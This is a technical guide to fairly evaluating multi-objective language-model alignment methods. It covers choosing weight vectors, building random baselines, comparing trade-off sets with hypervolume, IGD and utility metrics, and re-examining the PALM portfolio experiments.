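A Dirichlet draw almost never lands exactly on a corner, so a purely random portfolio contains no policy devoted to a single objective. Kim and colleagues compared portfolios by their worst approximation gap, which is the largest share of the achievable score that a portfolio loses at any test weight vector. On a task that trades helpfulness against safety, the worst gap was 5.3% for the two corner policies, 5.4% for the two policies that PALM selected, and 68% on average for two random draws. If PALM had been compared only with random draws, its search would have seemed responsible for a gain that the two corners achieve without any search. On the mathematics task, however,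 the corners did slightly worse than random draws, at 10.4% against 9.3%, while PALM reached 2.5%.

At a corner, training ignores the objectives with zero weight, so the result may be needlessly bad on them. Giving them a small positive weight, such as 0.02, avoids this. *Multi-Objective Optimization with Quantum-Annealing-Inspired Algorithms* (2026) drops extreme weight vectors in some experiments. Corners also use one run per objective, so a developer with three objectives and five runs has only two left for random draws. Because the benefit of corners varies so much between tasks, it makes sense to report results both with and without them.

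The main alternative to random draws is an equally spaced grid, in which every weight is a multiple of 1/H and the weights sum to one. Grids are easy to reproduce and leave no large gaps. They are simple with two objectives, because the second weight is one minus the first. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) explains that methods that rely on this don't extend easily to three or more objectives.

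Grids also grow quickly with the number of objectives. A grid with steps of 1/H has C(H + d − 1, d − 1) points for d objectives, where C is the binomial coefficient. In steps of 0.1, that means 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. A coarser grid has fewer points, but if H is smaller than d, every point gives at least one objective zero weight, a problem that *The MOEADr Package* (2018) describes. When H equals d, exactly one point gives every objective some weight, and with eight objectives that grid has 6,435 points.

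One remedy is to combine a coarse grid with a second copy shrunk towards the centre. *A Decomposition-Based Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm with Local Iterative Update* (2018) does this for eight or more objectives. Two layers with H = 2 need only 72 points for eight objectives, which is practical for evolutionary algorithms but far too many for fine-tuning runs. *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) lists other spacing schemes, including one that repeatedly adjusts the vectors to keep them well apart.

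A grid often has the wrong number of points for the budget. With three or more objectives, Kim and colleagues build the coarsest grid that has enough points and pick the required number at random. On a task with three objectives, their three-policy grid consisted of the corners and had a worst gap of 5.0%. Their five-policy version, drawn from a grid of six, had a worst gap of 13.7%. Adding policies to a portfolio cannot increase its gap, so the five-policy version must have lacked a corner, and its poor result is weak evidence about equal spacing.

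*Low-discrepancy points*, such as Sobol' points, are a compromise. They are deterministic sequences that fill a space evenly for almost any number of points. Adding the same random shift to every point, with values above 1 wrapping round to 0, produces a different set for each repeat. The points still need a correct mapping onto the simplex. With three objectives, for example, one can take two coordinates between 0 and 1, sort them, and use the lengths of the three pieces they cut the interval into as the weights. *Distributional Multi-objective Black-box Optimization for Diffusion-model Inference-time Multi-Target Generation* (2025) instead spreads its points over directions, on the positive part of a sphere. If a developer divides each direction by the sum of its entries, the resulting weights for two objectives are twice as dense at the centre as at the corners.

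### Choose the number of draws

Suppose there are two objectives, and an especially useful policy appears only when the first weight lies in an interval of width 0.2. Each uniform draw misses the interval with probability 0.8. The draws are independent, so the probability that all n miss is 0.8^n, which is 51% for three draws, 33% for five and 11% for ten. It takes 14 draws to bring this probability below 5%.

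This calculation is for one interval chosen in advance. An empty stretch of at least 0.2 somewhere on the line is much more likely. Three draws always leave one, because they cut the line into four pieces and at least one must be 0.25 or longer. Ten draws leave one 87% of the time. Equally spaced points with a random shift cover the line more evenly. Three such points miss a given interval of width 0.2 with probability 40%, and five or more never miss it.

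If a region has probability p under the chosen distribution, n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and it takes roughly 3/p draws to push that below 5%. Adding objectives shrinks p quickly. Under uniform sampling, the first weight exceeds 0.8 with a probability of 20% for two objectives, 4% for three and 0.8% for four. Ten draws therefore miss that region 11%, 66% and 92% of the time.

The baseline has to stay within the tested method's training budget, so a developer cannot keep adding draws until the gaps close. Kim and colleagues averaged over three random portfolios on the four-reward task and five on the others to even out lucky and unlucky draws.

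### Match everything else

The baseline should start from the same model as the tested method and use the same optimizer, number of steps, regularization and training prompts. It should also include any small additions to the reward. For example, in their mathematics task, Kim and colleagues give a fixed reward of −1 to any response that reaches the length limit without finishing, and a baseline without this rule would be trained on a different objective. Evaluation should use the same prompts and sampling settings for every policy.

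Regularization is easy to get wrong because the effect of the penalty for drifting from the starting model depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten while leaving the penalty alone makes the penalty ten times as strong relative to the rewards, unless the algorithm rescales the total afterwards, as GRPO does. The choice of weights also changes the scale of the total. If two standardized rewards are uncorrelated, their equally weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 1 when all the weight is on one reward. The figure is lower if the rewards conflict. Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of about −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness scores, and a Pearson correlation of that size would reduce the standard deviation to 0.42. The same penalty therefore keeps policies trained with roughly equal weights closer to the starting model. If only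 the tested method rescales the total, these balanced policies may look better for reasons unrelated to its choice of weights.

The same penalty strength can affect a steerable policy and a single-reward model differently. Lee and colleagues point out that each reward has an average weight of 1/M when a steerable policy is trained on M objectives, but full weight when a model is trained on that reward alone. They calculate that the penalty should be 1/M as strong to have the same effect on the part of the steerable policy's behaviour that doesn't depend on the stated preference.

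The baseline and the method being tested should also be tuned with equal effort. Lee and colleagues reimplemented two earlier methods, tried three learning rates for each, and chose among them using data separate from the final test. They also compared their own method with the strongest baseline at three learning rates, and the same method won each time.

### Signs of an accidentally weak baseline

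Most of these mistakes leave a recognizable pattern in the reward vectors, so a paper that plots them gives readers a chance to notice.

| Mistake | Typical sign in the results |
|---|---|
| Rewards on different scales | Baseline policies bunch at one end of the front, and large changes in weight hardly move them |
| A distribution that favours the centre | The baseline does well at balanced test weights and badly at lopsided ones |
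| No corners | Adding the single-objective policies removes most of the baseline's deficit |
| A single unlucky set of draws | Results change greatly with new draws, or a larger portfolio does worse than a smaller one |
| Shorter training or poor tuning | Baseline policies score lower on every objective than the tested method's policies at similar weights |

Poor training, in the last row, pulls the whole front inwards, whereas badly placed weights leave gaps along the front but don't stop individual policies from reaching it. A developer can check for poor training by running the baseline's training code on the weight vectors that the tested method chose. If the resulting policies are worse than the method's own by more than the usual variation between training seeds, something other than the weights differs between the two.

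## Measuring the quality of a set of trade-offs

A tested method and its random baseline each produce several reward vectors, and usually neither set is better across all trade-offs. Researchers compare the sets by reducing each to a single number, but there are many ways to do this, and two of them can rank the same two sets in opposite orders.

### Hypervolume by hand

The hypervolume of a set Y of reward vectors, with reference point z, is

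HV(Y; z) = volume of the union of the boxes [z, r] for all r in Y

where [z, r] is the box that r dominates above z. With two objectives, we can sort the policies by their first reward, from highest to lowest, and add up the area that each contributes beyond the ones before it.

Three policies that score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) have a hypervolume of 0.48 when the reference point is (0, 0). The first dominates a rectangle of area 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The second adds a strip 0.6 wide and 0.4 high, with an area of 0.24, and the third adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

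Calculating the volume exactly becomes slow with many objectives. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, estimates the volume instead. It scales every objective to run from 0 to 1, draws 200,000 random points from the resulting cube and finds the share that at least one policy dominates. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.001.

Hypervolume is popular in large part because it is *Pareto compliant*. If, for every policy in set B, set A contains one that is at least as good on every objective, then B cannot have the larger hypervolume. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, point out that several widely used metrics lack this property. Averaging each objective over the set also lacks it. They recommend hypervolume as the usual first choice.

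### Two sets that change places

Suppose one method produces two lopsided policies with rewards S1 = {(0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9)}, and another produces one balanced policy with rewards S2 = {(0.6, 0.6)}. A user's *utility* is the weighted sum of the rewards, and each user picks the policy in the set that gives them the highest utility.

| Measure | S1 | S2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, reference point (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.36 | S2 |
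| Hypervolume, reference point (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.47 | 1.21 | S1 |
| Average utility over uniform weights | 0.725 | 0.6 | S1 |
| Utility at the worst weight | 0.55 | 0.6 | S2 |

If the first objective has weight w, S1 gives a utility of 0.55 + 0.7 × |w − 0.5|. This is lowest at equal weights and averages 0.725. S2 gives 0.6 at every weight, so S2 is better only when w lies between 0.43 and 0.57.

The hypervolume result depends on how low the reference point is. Lowering it by c on both objectives changes S1's lead to 0.6c − 0.04, so S1 moves ahead once c exceeds about 0.07. This happens because S1 has two extreme policies, and a lower reference point adds long strips of area beneath them. Li and colleagues give a similar example with costs, where lower values are better. With the reference point at (6, 6), two extreme solutions have a hypervolume of 11 and four balanced ones have 19. With it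 at (11, 11), the extreme solutions lead by 96 to 94.

All four rows of the table are correct, so the choice of metric has to depend on what the developer claims. A developer who claims that users with varied priorities will be better off on average should report average utility over a distribution of weights that resembles those users' priorities. One who claims that no user loses much should report a worst-case measure. Hypervolume suits claims about coverage of the front when nobody knows how users will value the objectives.

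Sometimes the intended use makes part of the front irrelevant. Li and colleagues describe two sets of software tests that trade code coverage against cost. Eight common metrics all rank one set higher, but a team that needs full coverage would choose the other, which achieves it at a cost of 450 instead of 500. Li and colleagues advise removing solutions that nobody would want before computing any metric. For a chat assistant, one such solution might be a policy that refuses every request, which can add hypervolume through its harmlessness score.

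Hayes and colleagues object to hypervolume more generally, because its units don't correspond to anything a user values. One extra policy at the end of a front can add a lot of volume even if no user wants it, while a valuable policy close to existing ones adds little. They also consider hypervolume inapplicable when utility is known to be a weighted sum, because policies in a dent in the front then add volume but no utility. The earlier example with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) is an extreme case. With the reference point at (0, 0), all the hypervolume comes from (0.4, 0.4), which no weighted sum selects. Together, the other two policies have zero hypervolume but an average utility of 0.75. Since most alignment methods optimize a weighted sum, this objection applies to much of the literature that reports hypervolume.

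### Where to put the reference point

The usual advice is to place the reference point slightly below the *nadir point*, which combines the worst value of each objective on the Pareto front. If the reference point is at the nadir point itself, the ends of a two-objective front add nothing to the hypervolume. In *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues found that different papers had used margins of 1%, 10%, 40% and 100% on the same test problem.

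One proposed rule sets the margin below the nadir point so that each policy has equal influence. Suppose n policies are evenly spaced along a straight front with two objectives. Each middle policy contributes a square whose sides equal the spacing. Each end policy contributes a rectangle with one side equal to the spacing and the other equal to the margin. These contributions are equal when the margin is 1/(n − 1) of the front's range. The margin should therefore be 10% for eleven policies but 50% for three, so the common 10% margin undervalues the ends of a small portfolio.

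This difference would determine whether S1 or S2 scores higher. If the front consists of their three policies, its nadir point is (0.2, 0.2) and its range is 0.7 on each objective. A 10% margin puts the reference point at (0.13, 0.13), where S2 scores 0.22 and S1 scores 0.10. The 50% margin puts it at (−0.15, −0.15), where S1 scores 0.61 and S2 scores 0.56. The rule assumes a straight front and ours bulges slightly, so it does not settle which margin is right.

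With three objectives, the problem can be worse. In *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022) compared four sets of 66 points on a flat triangular front. The evenly spread set looks best, but it had the largest hypervolume only at margins of 6% to 29%. At smaller margins, a set with no points on the edges scored highest, and at larger margins, sets with most or all of their points on the edges did. When the triangle was inverted, the even set had the largest hypervolume at every margin they tried.

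They call the sensitive case an "inverted" triangle because they minimize costs. In terms of rewards, it is the front r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 1, where each corner is best on one objective and worst on the other two. Policies trained on a single reward could easily produce that shape. Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang suggest trying more than one reference point, such as margins of 20% and 100%, and adding another metric if the results disagree.

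Many researchers derive the reference point from the pooled results of all the methods they compare. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) does this with a 10% margin so that every undominated point counts. For MAESTRO, their steerable policy, Lee and colleagues also take the lowest value of each reward over all methods and all evaluated preferences, then subtract 10% of the range.

Pooling makes the ranking of two methods depend on a third. With only S1 and S2 in the pool, the reference point is (0.13, 0.13) and S2 has the larger hypervolume. If we add a poor method whose single policy scores (−0.4, −0.4), the reference point moves to (−0.53, −0.53). S1 then has the larger hypervolume, 1.55 compared with 1.28, although neither set has changed. Pooling also makes hypervolumes incomparable across papers.

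Hypervolume can become nearly useless when a single very bad result sets the reference point. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) takes reference points for several test problems from the worst proposal in any run of any method. For DTLZ1, one of these problems, the reference point is about (511, 529), while the front runs from 0 to 0.5 on each objective. A single solution at one end of the front achieves 99.9% of the maximum hypervolume, so covering the rest of the front barely changes the score.

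If a metric has a natural lower bound, that bound can serve as the reference point, with no need to pool results. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses an accuracy of zero as the reference point for most of its datasets. Reward models often have no such bound. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) and *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) take the reference point from randomly sampled solutions, with a 10% margin. A developer could similarly fix the reference point using the starting model and the random-weight policies, so that adding another method would not change existing scores.

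A distant reference point can also be a deliberate choice. In *Hypervolume Maximization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues train a network to represent a whole front, and they move the reference point beyond the nadir point to give the ends of the front more weight. Anyone who does this in an evaluation should say so, because a distant point favours methods that train single-objective policies.

### Distances to a front

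Other metrics compare a set with a reference front R. *Inverted generational distance*, or IGD, is the average distance from each point of R to the nearest policy in the set:

IGD(Y) = (1/|R|) × Σ over r in R of the distance from r to its nearest point in Y

A lower IGD is better. If R consists of the three policies above, S1 matches two of them and lies 0.5 from the third, so its IGD is 0.17, while S2 has an IGD of 0.33.

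IGD needs a dense, evenly spaced reference front, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers usually pool the undominated results of all methods instead, which can mislead badly. Li and colleagues compare two sets of objective values, where lower is better: {(1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1)} and {(0.75, 10), (3, 3), (10, 0.75)}. Almost anyone would choose the first set, but the second has the better IGD (1.08 versus 2.80) because the pooled front includes its two extreme points, which are far from everything in the first set. In another of their examples, adding a third set to the pool reverses the IGD ranking of the first two.

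IGD can favor a set with worse coverage even when the reference front is uniform. Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang built a set of 78 points that left one edge of a triangular front empty. Its IGD was 0.017, compared with 0.042 for an evenly spread set of the same size (lower is better), because each of its points coincided with one of the 91 reference points. IGD is also not Pareto compliant. A variant called IGD+ corrects this by counting only the objectives on which the policy falls short of the reference point.

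The *additive epsilon indicator* is the smallest ε such that, for every point on the reference front, the set contains a policy at most ε worse on each objective. S1 has an ε of 0.4, because its nearest substitute for (0.6, 0.6) is 0.4 worse on one objective. S2 has an ε of 0.3. A multiplicative version measures the shortfall as a proportion and only makes sense for positive rewards.

Hayes and colleagues consider epsilon more useful than hypervolume because it bounds what a user can lose. If no reward falls short by more than ε, no weighted sum does either, since the weights add to one. The bound can be loose. For S1 it is 0.4, but no user with a weighted-sum utility loses more than 0.05. Epsilon also depends on a single worst point, so sets that differ everywhere else can receive the same score.

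*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies and needs no reference front. With the policies' values sorted on each objective, it is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbours over all objectives, divided by the number of policies minus one. Lower is better. The three policies above have a sparsity of 0.25, and S1 has 0.98. Sparsity is undefined for S2, because a single policy has no neighbours.

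A set of policies can score well on sparsity because it fails to cover the front. The policies (0.61, 0.59), (0.60, 0.60) and (0.59, 0.61) have a sparsity of 0.0002, though they offer users almost no choice. A steerable policy that ignores its weights would produce a cluster like this. Hayes and colleagues argue that, of two sets with equal hypervolume, users should want the one with more spread. Sparsity is also computed by sorting the policies on each objective separately, so with three or more objectives, policies that are adjacent on one may be far apart on the others. Low sparsity is therefore worth reporting only for sets that reach the ends of the front.

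### Utility, with and without the stated weights

*Expected utility* is the average, over a distribution of weights, of the best weighted sum in the set:

EU(Y) = E_w[ max over r in Y of w·r ]

where w·r is the weighted sum of the rewards in r. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) credits this metric to Zintgraf and colleagues (2015), and *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses it. It needs no reference point, but it does need a distribution of weights. S1's expected utility is 0.77 for a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 0.5 and 0.64 for concentration 5. S2 would overtake it only at a concentration above about 15, when nearly all users want a balance.

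For a steerable policy, some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *One Policy, Many Styles* score the behaviour that the model produces when it receives w, even if another setting would have served that user better. Lee and colleagues call this the *inner product*:

IP = average over w of w·r(w)

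where r(w) is the reward vector of the model when it receives w. We will keep "expected utility" for the best policy in the set and "inner product" for the one that the stated weights produce. Expected utility suits a portfolio whose users can compare the policies and choose. The inner product suits a model that users control by stating weights.

Three further measures concern the worst case. Kim and colleagues' *worst-case approximation gap* is

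max over w of (opt(w) − best score in the portfolio at w) / opt(w)

where opt(w) is the best achievable score at w. Lee and colleagues' *minimum scalarized return* is the lowest value of w·r(w) over the evaluated weights. Their *preference gap* is the highest value minus the lowest.

The approximation gap and the minimum scalarized return, which is the utility at the worst weight, can rank sets differently. If only the three policies are achievable, S1's largest gap is 8%, at equal weights, and S2's is 33%, at the corners. S1 is therefore better by the approximation gap, although S2 has the higher minimum scalarized return. The rankings differ because the approximation gap compares each user's result with the best that user could have had, while the minimum scalarized return compares it with zero.

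Nobody knows opt(w) for a language model. Kim and colleagues interpret it as the performance the available fine-tuning procedure can achieve, so a poorly trained comparison policy makes the gap look smaller than it is. A sparse set of test weights can also hide the gap. S1 falls short only between weights of 0.43 and 0.57, so tests at 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 would find no gap.

Comparing three models shows which metrics detect a failure to steer. The first always returns the best of the three policies for the weights it receives. The second ignores the weights and always behaves like (0.6, 0.6). The third swaps the two weights, so it returns the best policy for the opposite preference.

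| Measure, with uniform weights | Follows the weights | Ignores them | Reverses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, reference point (0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Expected utility | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Worst-case approximation gap | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Inner product | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Minimum scalarized return | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Preference gap (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |

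The metrics in the first three rows cannot distinguish a model that follows the weights from one that reverses them, because they depend only on the set of reward vectors, not on which weights produced which vector. IGD, epsilon and sparsity have the same limitation.

The model that ignores the weights has a perfect preference gap and ties for the best minimum scalarized return. Lee and colleagues warn that a small preference gap can mean the policy ignores preferences, and they advise reading it together with the minimum scalarized return and the front itself. But the minimum scalarized return does not help here, because a policy that ignores the weights can do as well on it as one that follows them. A fixed policy's lowest weighted sum over all weights is its lowest reward. If developers may mix policies, the minimax theorem from game theory implies that the best fixed policy achieves the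 same minimum as an ideal steerable one.

Hypervolume and the inner product penalize the model that ignores its weights, but only relative to an equally capable model. A better-trained model that always scored (0.75, 0.75) would beat the ideal steerable model in the table on both hypervolume (0.56 to 0.48) and inner product (0.75 to 0.73), so a high score on either metric doesn't prove that a model is steerable. The two metrics can also disagree. On Lee and colleagues' summarization task, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of five methods but the highest inner product.

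### When the reward scale changes

Multiplying one reward by ten multiplies every hypervolume by ten, provided the reference point is rescaled too, so the ranking stays the same. Rankings from metrics built on weighted sums can change. If the first reward in our example is multiplied by ten, S1 becomes {(9, 0.2), (2, 0.9)} and S2 becomes {(6, 0.6)}. The worst weight for both sets now puts everything on the second objective, where S1 wins by 0.9 to 0.6, whereas S2 won at the worst weight before the change. The ranking by the additive epsilon indicator, where lower is better, also reverses, because S1 stays at 0.4 while S2 rises from 0.3 to 3.

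Even adding a constant to a reward can change which set has the higher minimum scalarized return. Adding 1 to the first reward again moves the worst weight to the second objective, so S1 wins that comparison. The order on expected utility stays the same, because every policy gains the same amount at a given weight. The zero point of a reward model is often arbitrary, so this sensitivity is a real weakness of the minimum scalarized return.

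Relative gaps also depend on the zero point. Adding 10 to both rewards cuts S1's worst-case approximation gap from 8% to 0.5% without changing any behaviour. The percentage is meaningless if opt(w) is negative, and Kim and colleagues assume that opt(w) is nonnegative. Reporting the gap in reward units avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the units.

### Larger sets score higher

Adding a policy to a set never reduces its hypervolume or expected utility, and never increases its epsilon or approximation gap. On the straight front discussed earlier, ten policies in random positions have a larger hypervolume on average than three in the best positions. In a comparison between sets of those sizes, random weights would score better only because they had seven more policies.

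Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang faced this problem when comparing evolutionary algorithms that returned between 210 and 5,985 solutions. To make the comparison fairer, they greedily selected 210 solutions from each result to maximize hypervolume. On their test problem, the best 100 solutions already had almost the same hypervolume as all 5,985. Portfolios of language models are usually much too small for hypervolume to level off like this.

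Steerable policies create a less obvious version of the problem. An evaluator can query one model at 11 weights or at 101, and the extra queries can only raise the hypervolume. Sparsity is especially easy to improve by adding queries. For n evenly spaced points on the straight front, it equals 2/(n − 1)², so going from 3 points to 11 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.02. More queries give no built-in advantage on the inner product, because it is averaged over all the queries, not just a selected subset.

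### Noise can look like a better front

Evaluators estimate each reward vector from a limited number of responses. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 100 responses has a standard error of 0.05. These errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but they affect hypervolume unequally, because a positive error can push a policy onto the estimated front, while a negative one may leave it dominated by another policy.

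Suppose a model ignores the weights it is given and always has a true reward vector of (0.6, 0.6), so its true hypervolume is 0.36. An evaluator queries it at several weights, and each estimated reward is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low with equal probability.

With a single query, the four possible estimates are (0.65, 0.65), (0.65, 0.55), (0.55, 0.65) and (0.55, 0.55). Their areas average exactly 0.36, so the estimate is unbiased. With eleven queries, there is a 96% chance that at least one estimate is (0.65, 0.65), which alone has an area of 0.42.

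| Number of queries | Average estimated hypervolume | Excess over the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.405 | 12% |
| 11 | 0.422 | 17% |

The model appears to improve because the evaluator tests it more often, and the scattered estimates can resemble a small front. The bias is largest when the differences between policies are small compared with the noise, as they are here. When policies are far apart and the errors in the two rewards are independent, high and low errors cancel on average. A method whose policies cluster therefore gains more from noise than one whose policies are well spread. Using the same prompts for every policy helps, because part of the error then shifts all the estimates together.

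Expected utility has the same upward bias, since it takes the policy with the best estimate at each weight. The inner product is unbiased because it involves no such selection. Noise lowers the minimum scalarized return and raises the preference gap, so both look worse than they should.

The bias grows if a developer also uses the estimates to choose which policies to keep. Picking the undominated policies from many training runs or checkpoints favours those whose scores were raised by chance errors, and scoring them on the same responses counts those errors as quality. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* reports hypervolume on the validation data in its main results to judge how well each algorithm searches. That is reasonable for this purpose, but such scores tend to overstate performance on new data.

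The remedy is to choose policies using one set of prompts and score them on another. For expected utility, the developer records which policy looks best at each weight on the first set, then averages the scores of those choices on the second. This removes the selection bias. For hypervolume, it only reduces the bias, because taking the union of the new boxes again favours lucky errors wherever policies lie close together. Sampling more responses per policy reduces the remaining bias, and sampling four times as many halves the standard error.

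## Testing methods that choose which weights to train

A developer who can fine-tune only five models would like to train them at the five most useful weight vectors. Kim and colleagues designed PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs) to find such vectors. On four language-model tasks, it produced much better portfolios than randomly drawn weights did. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from PALM's choice of weights, because PALM also tried more policies than the random baseline, and the baseline included no weight vectors that put all the weight on one objective.

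### How PALM chooses weights

PALM first builds a grid of candidates on the weight simplex, using two parameters, α and μ, to set the spacing. The permitted raw weights are 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1. To make a weight vector, PALM gives one objective a raw weight of 1, gives each of the others any permitted value, and divides every weight by the total. On a mathematics task with two rewards, Kim and colleagues used α = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, which gave raw weights of 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1. These produce 13 weight vectors, in which the smaller weight is 0, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.43 or 0.5.

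The grid combines proportional and even spacing. Even spacing can cause large relative errors for lopsided preferences. On a grid with steps of 0.1, a user with weights (0.95, 0.05) may have to use (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the weight on the second objective. Purely proportional spacing avoids this but needs ever more points as a weight approaches zero, so PALM stops at α. The resulting grid is finer than an even one near the corners only if α is small enough. With α = 0.2, the smallest positive weight is 0.17, while 13 evenly spaced points would include 0.08. With α = 0.01, which one of the safety portfolios uses, the grid has six positive weights below 0.1, compared with two on an even grid of the same size.

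Training a policy at every grid point would take far too much compute, since the largest grid in the experiments has 14,911 points. PALM therefore uses a *lazy search*. For each grid point, it tracks the best score any existing policy achieves and an upper bound on the best achievable score, opt(w). It trains the next policy at the point where this score falls furthest below the bound, after allowing for a tolerance. The search stops when every grid point is within the tolerance.

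The most useful upper bound comes from geometry. A fixed policy's weighted sum changes linearly with the weights, and opt(w) is the highest of these straight lines at each w, so it is a convex function. Between two weight vectors w and v, it can never rise above the straight line that joins their values:

opt(λw + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λ opt(w) + (1 − λ) opt(v)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Two further bounds use the size of the rewards to limit how much opt(w) can change between nearby weight vectors.

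In the earlier example with four policies, suppose the grid has helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and PALM has already trained at the two corners, which gave it Policies 1 and 3. Each scores 9 at its own corner, so no policy can score more than 9 at equal weights, where these two score only 5.5. PALM trains at 0.5 and obtains Policy 2, which scores 7 there. The bound at 0.75 is now 8, halfway between 9 and 7, and Policy 1 already scores 7.25. With a tolerance of 10%, the search stops after three runs. With a tolerance of 5%, it would also train at 0.25 and 0.75 but obtain Policies 3 and 1 again, because 7.25 is the best possible score at both points.

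The bounds treat every trained policy as optimal for its own weights. If a training run produces a poor policy, the computed bound is too low and the search may stop too soon. Kim and colleagues prove that training error adds to the portfolio's error.

Finally, PALM prunes its set of policies. A policy covers a grid point if its score there is close enough to the upper bound. PALM keeps the policy that covers the most points, then the one that covers the most of the remaining points, and continues until the kept policies cover the whole grid.

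For d objectives, Kim and colleagues prove that a portfolio of at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1)

policies comes within a fraction 2μ of the best achievable score at every weight vector, apart from an additive error that shrinks with α and, if training includes a drift penalty, with μ. The bound is loose. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the permitted relative loss is 10%, and the bound allows 1,109 policies for two objectives and about 680 million for four. It shows that a finite portfolio exists and how its size grows as the tolerances tighten, but it gives no reason to expect that five chosen policies will beat five random ones. The experiments also tune the tolerances for search and pruning independently, without enforcing all of the theorem's conditions. So the case for PALM over random weights rests on the measured gaps.

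### Four language-model tasks

Two of the tasks require training. For RLVR-GSM, a set of mathematics problems, Kim and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One reward measures helpfulness, and the other rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. For HelpSteer, they fine-tuned the same model with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small number of added parameters. They chose coherence, safety, code readability and a score called Prometheus from the 19 scores that a reward model produces, preferring scores that overlapped little.

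The other two tasks use MOD, a decoding-time method that runs one existing model per reward and mixes their next-token scores according to the weights. Safety Alignment trades helpfulness against safety, and Helpful Assistants combines helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In these tasks a new policy is just a new mixture of existing models, so evaluating it requires no training.

The table gives each portfolio's worst approximation gap over the test weights (lower is better). The last column gives the number of policies PALM obtained before pruning. The other two methods kept every policy they obtained.

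| Task | Policies kept | PALM | Evenly spaced weights | Random weights | Policies PALM obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% | 11–12 |
| Helpful Assistants | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 26.3% | 14 |
| Safety Alignment | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 8 |
| RLVR-GSM | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 6–13 |
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | 2.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 3–13 |

PALM had a smaller worst gap than random weights in all 15 such comparisons across tasks and sizes, and a smaller one than evenly spaced weights in 14, with the other a near tie. Random weights beat evenly spaced ones only on RLVR-GSM with two policies, where the evenly spaced weights are the two corners. A single policy chosen by PALM had a worst gap of 7.8% on that task, better than either the random or the evenly spaced pair, so the useful weights there apparently lie in the middle.

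Evenly spaced weights can waste a policy by training one that behaves almost the same as another. On Safety Alignment, Kim and colleagues asked the models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The safety model alone oddly answered that it is not wrong, and the equal-weights mixture gave almost the same answer, plus a few garbled words. PALM's third policy, with a helpfulness weight of 0.70, replied that people generally consider it wrong. This is a single prompt, but it is consistent with the measured gaps. With three policies, PALM's worst gap was 1.6%, compared with 3.2% for the even portfolio.

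The HelpSteer results change if we measure the gap in reward units (the additive gap) instead of percentages. With three policies, random weights had the smallest worst additive gap, at 0.138, compared with 0.171 for PALM and 0.465 for evenly spaced weights. They were also ahead, 0.144 to 0.172, when Kim and colleagues evaluated the same portfolios on all 19 scores. With five policies and four scores, PALM was ahead, but by less than in percentages. Its worst additive gap was about half that of random weights (0.065 against 0.122), whereas its worst percentage gap was a sixth of theirs.

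The two measures differ so much because Kim and colleagues standardized the HelpSteer scores on responses from the starting model. That model therefore scores about zero, and opt(w) is roughly the improvement that training achieves. At weights where training achieves little, a small loss in reward is a large percentage of that improvement. PALM also had an advantage on percentages because the procedure for selecting its final portfolios minimized the worst percentage gap on a separate set of weights. The 41% for random weights is a loss of some users' potential gains, but it exaggerates how far the portfolios differ in average reward.

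Random weights also look worse in worst-case results than in averages. On HelpSteer with five policies, the average gap over the test weights was 1.1% for PALM, 3.7% for evenly spaced weights and 4.9% for random ones. With two or three policies, the average gap for random weights was less than half that for evenly spaced weights.

### How much the missing corners explain

On Safety Alignment, the two corners alone have a worst gap of 5.3%, and adding policies cannot increase it. A random baseline made of the two corners and two random draws would therefore have had a worst gap of at most 5.3%, instead of 53.2%. That change alone would have removed at least 90% of PALM's lead over random weights.

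The same reasoning applies to Helpful Assistants, where the worst gap is 5.0% for the three corners and 26.3% for six random policies. Including the corners would have removed at least four fifths of the difference. In both tasks, the corners are the existing models that MOD mixes. A developer has them before drawing any weights, so a random baseline that leaves them out is weaker than anything a developer would use.

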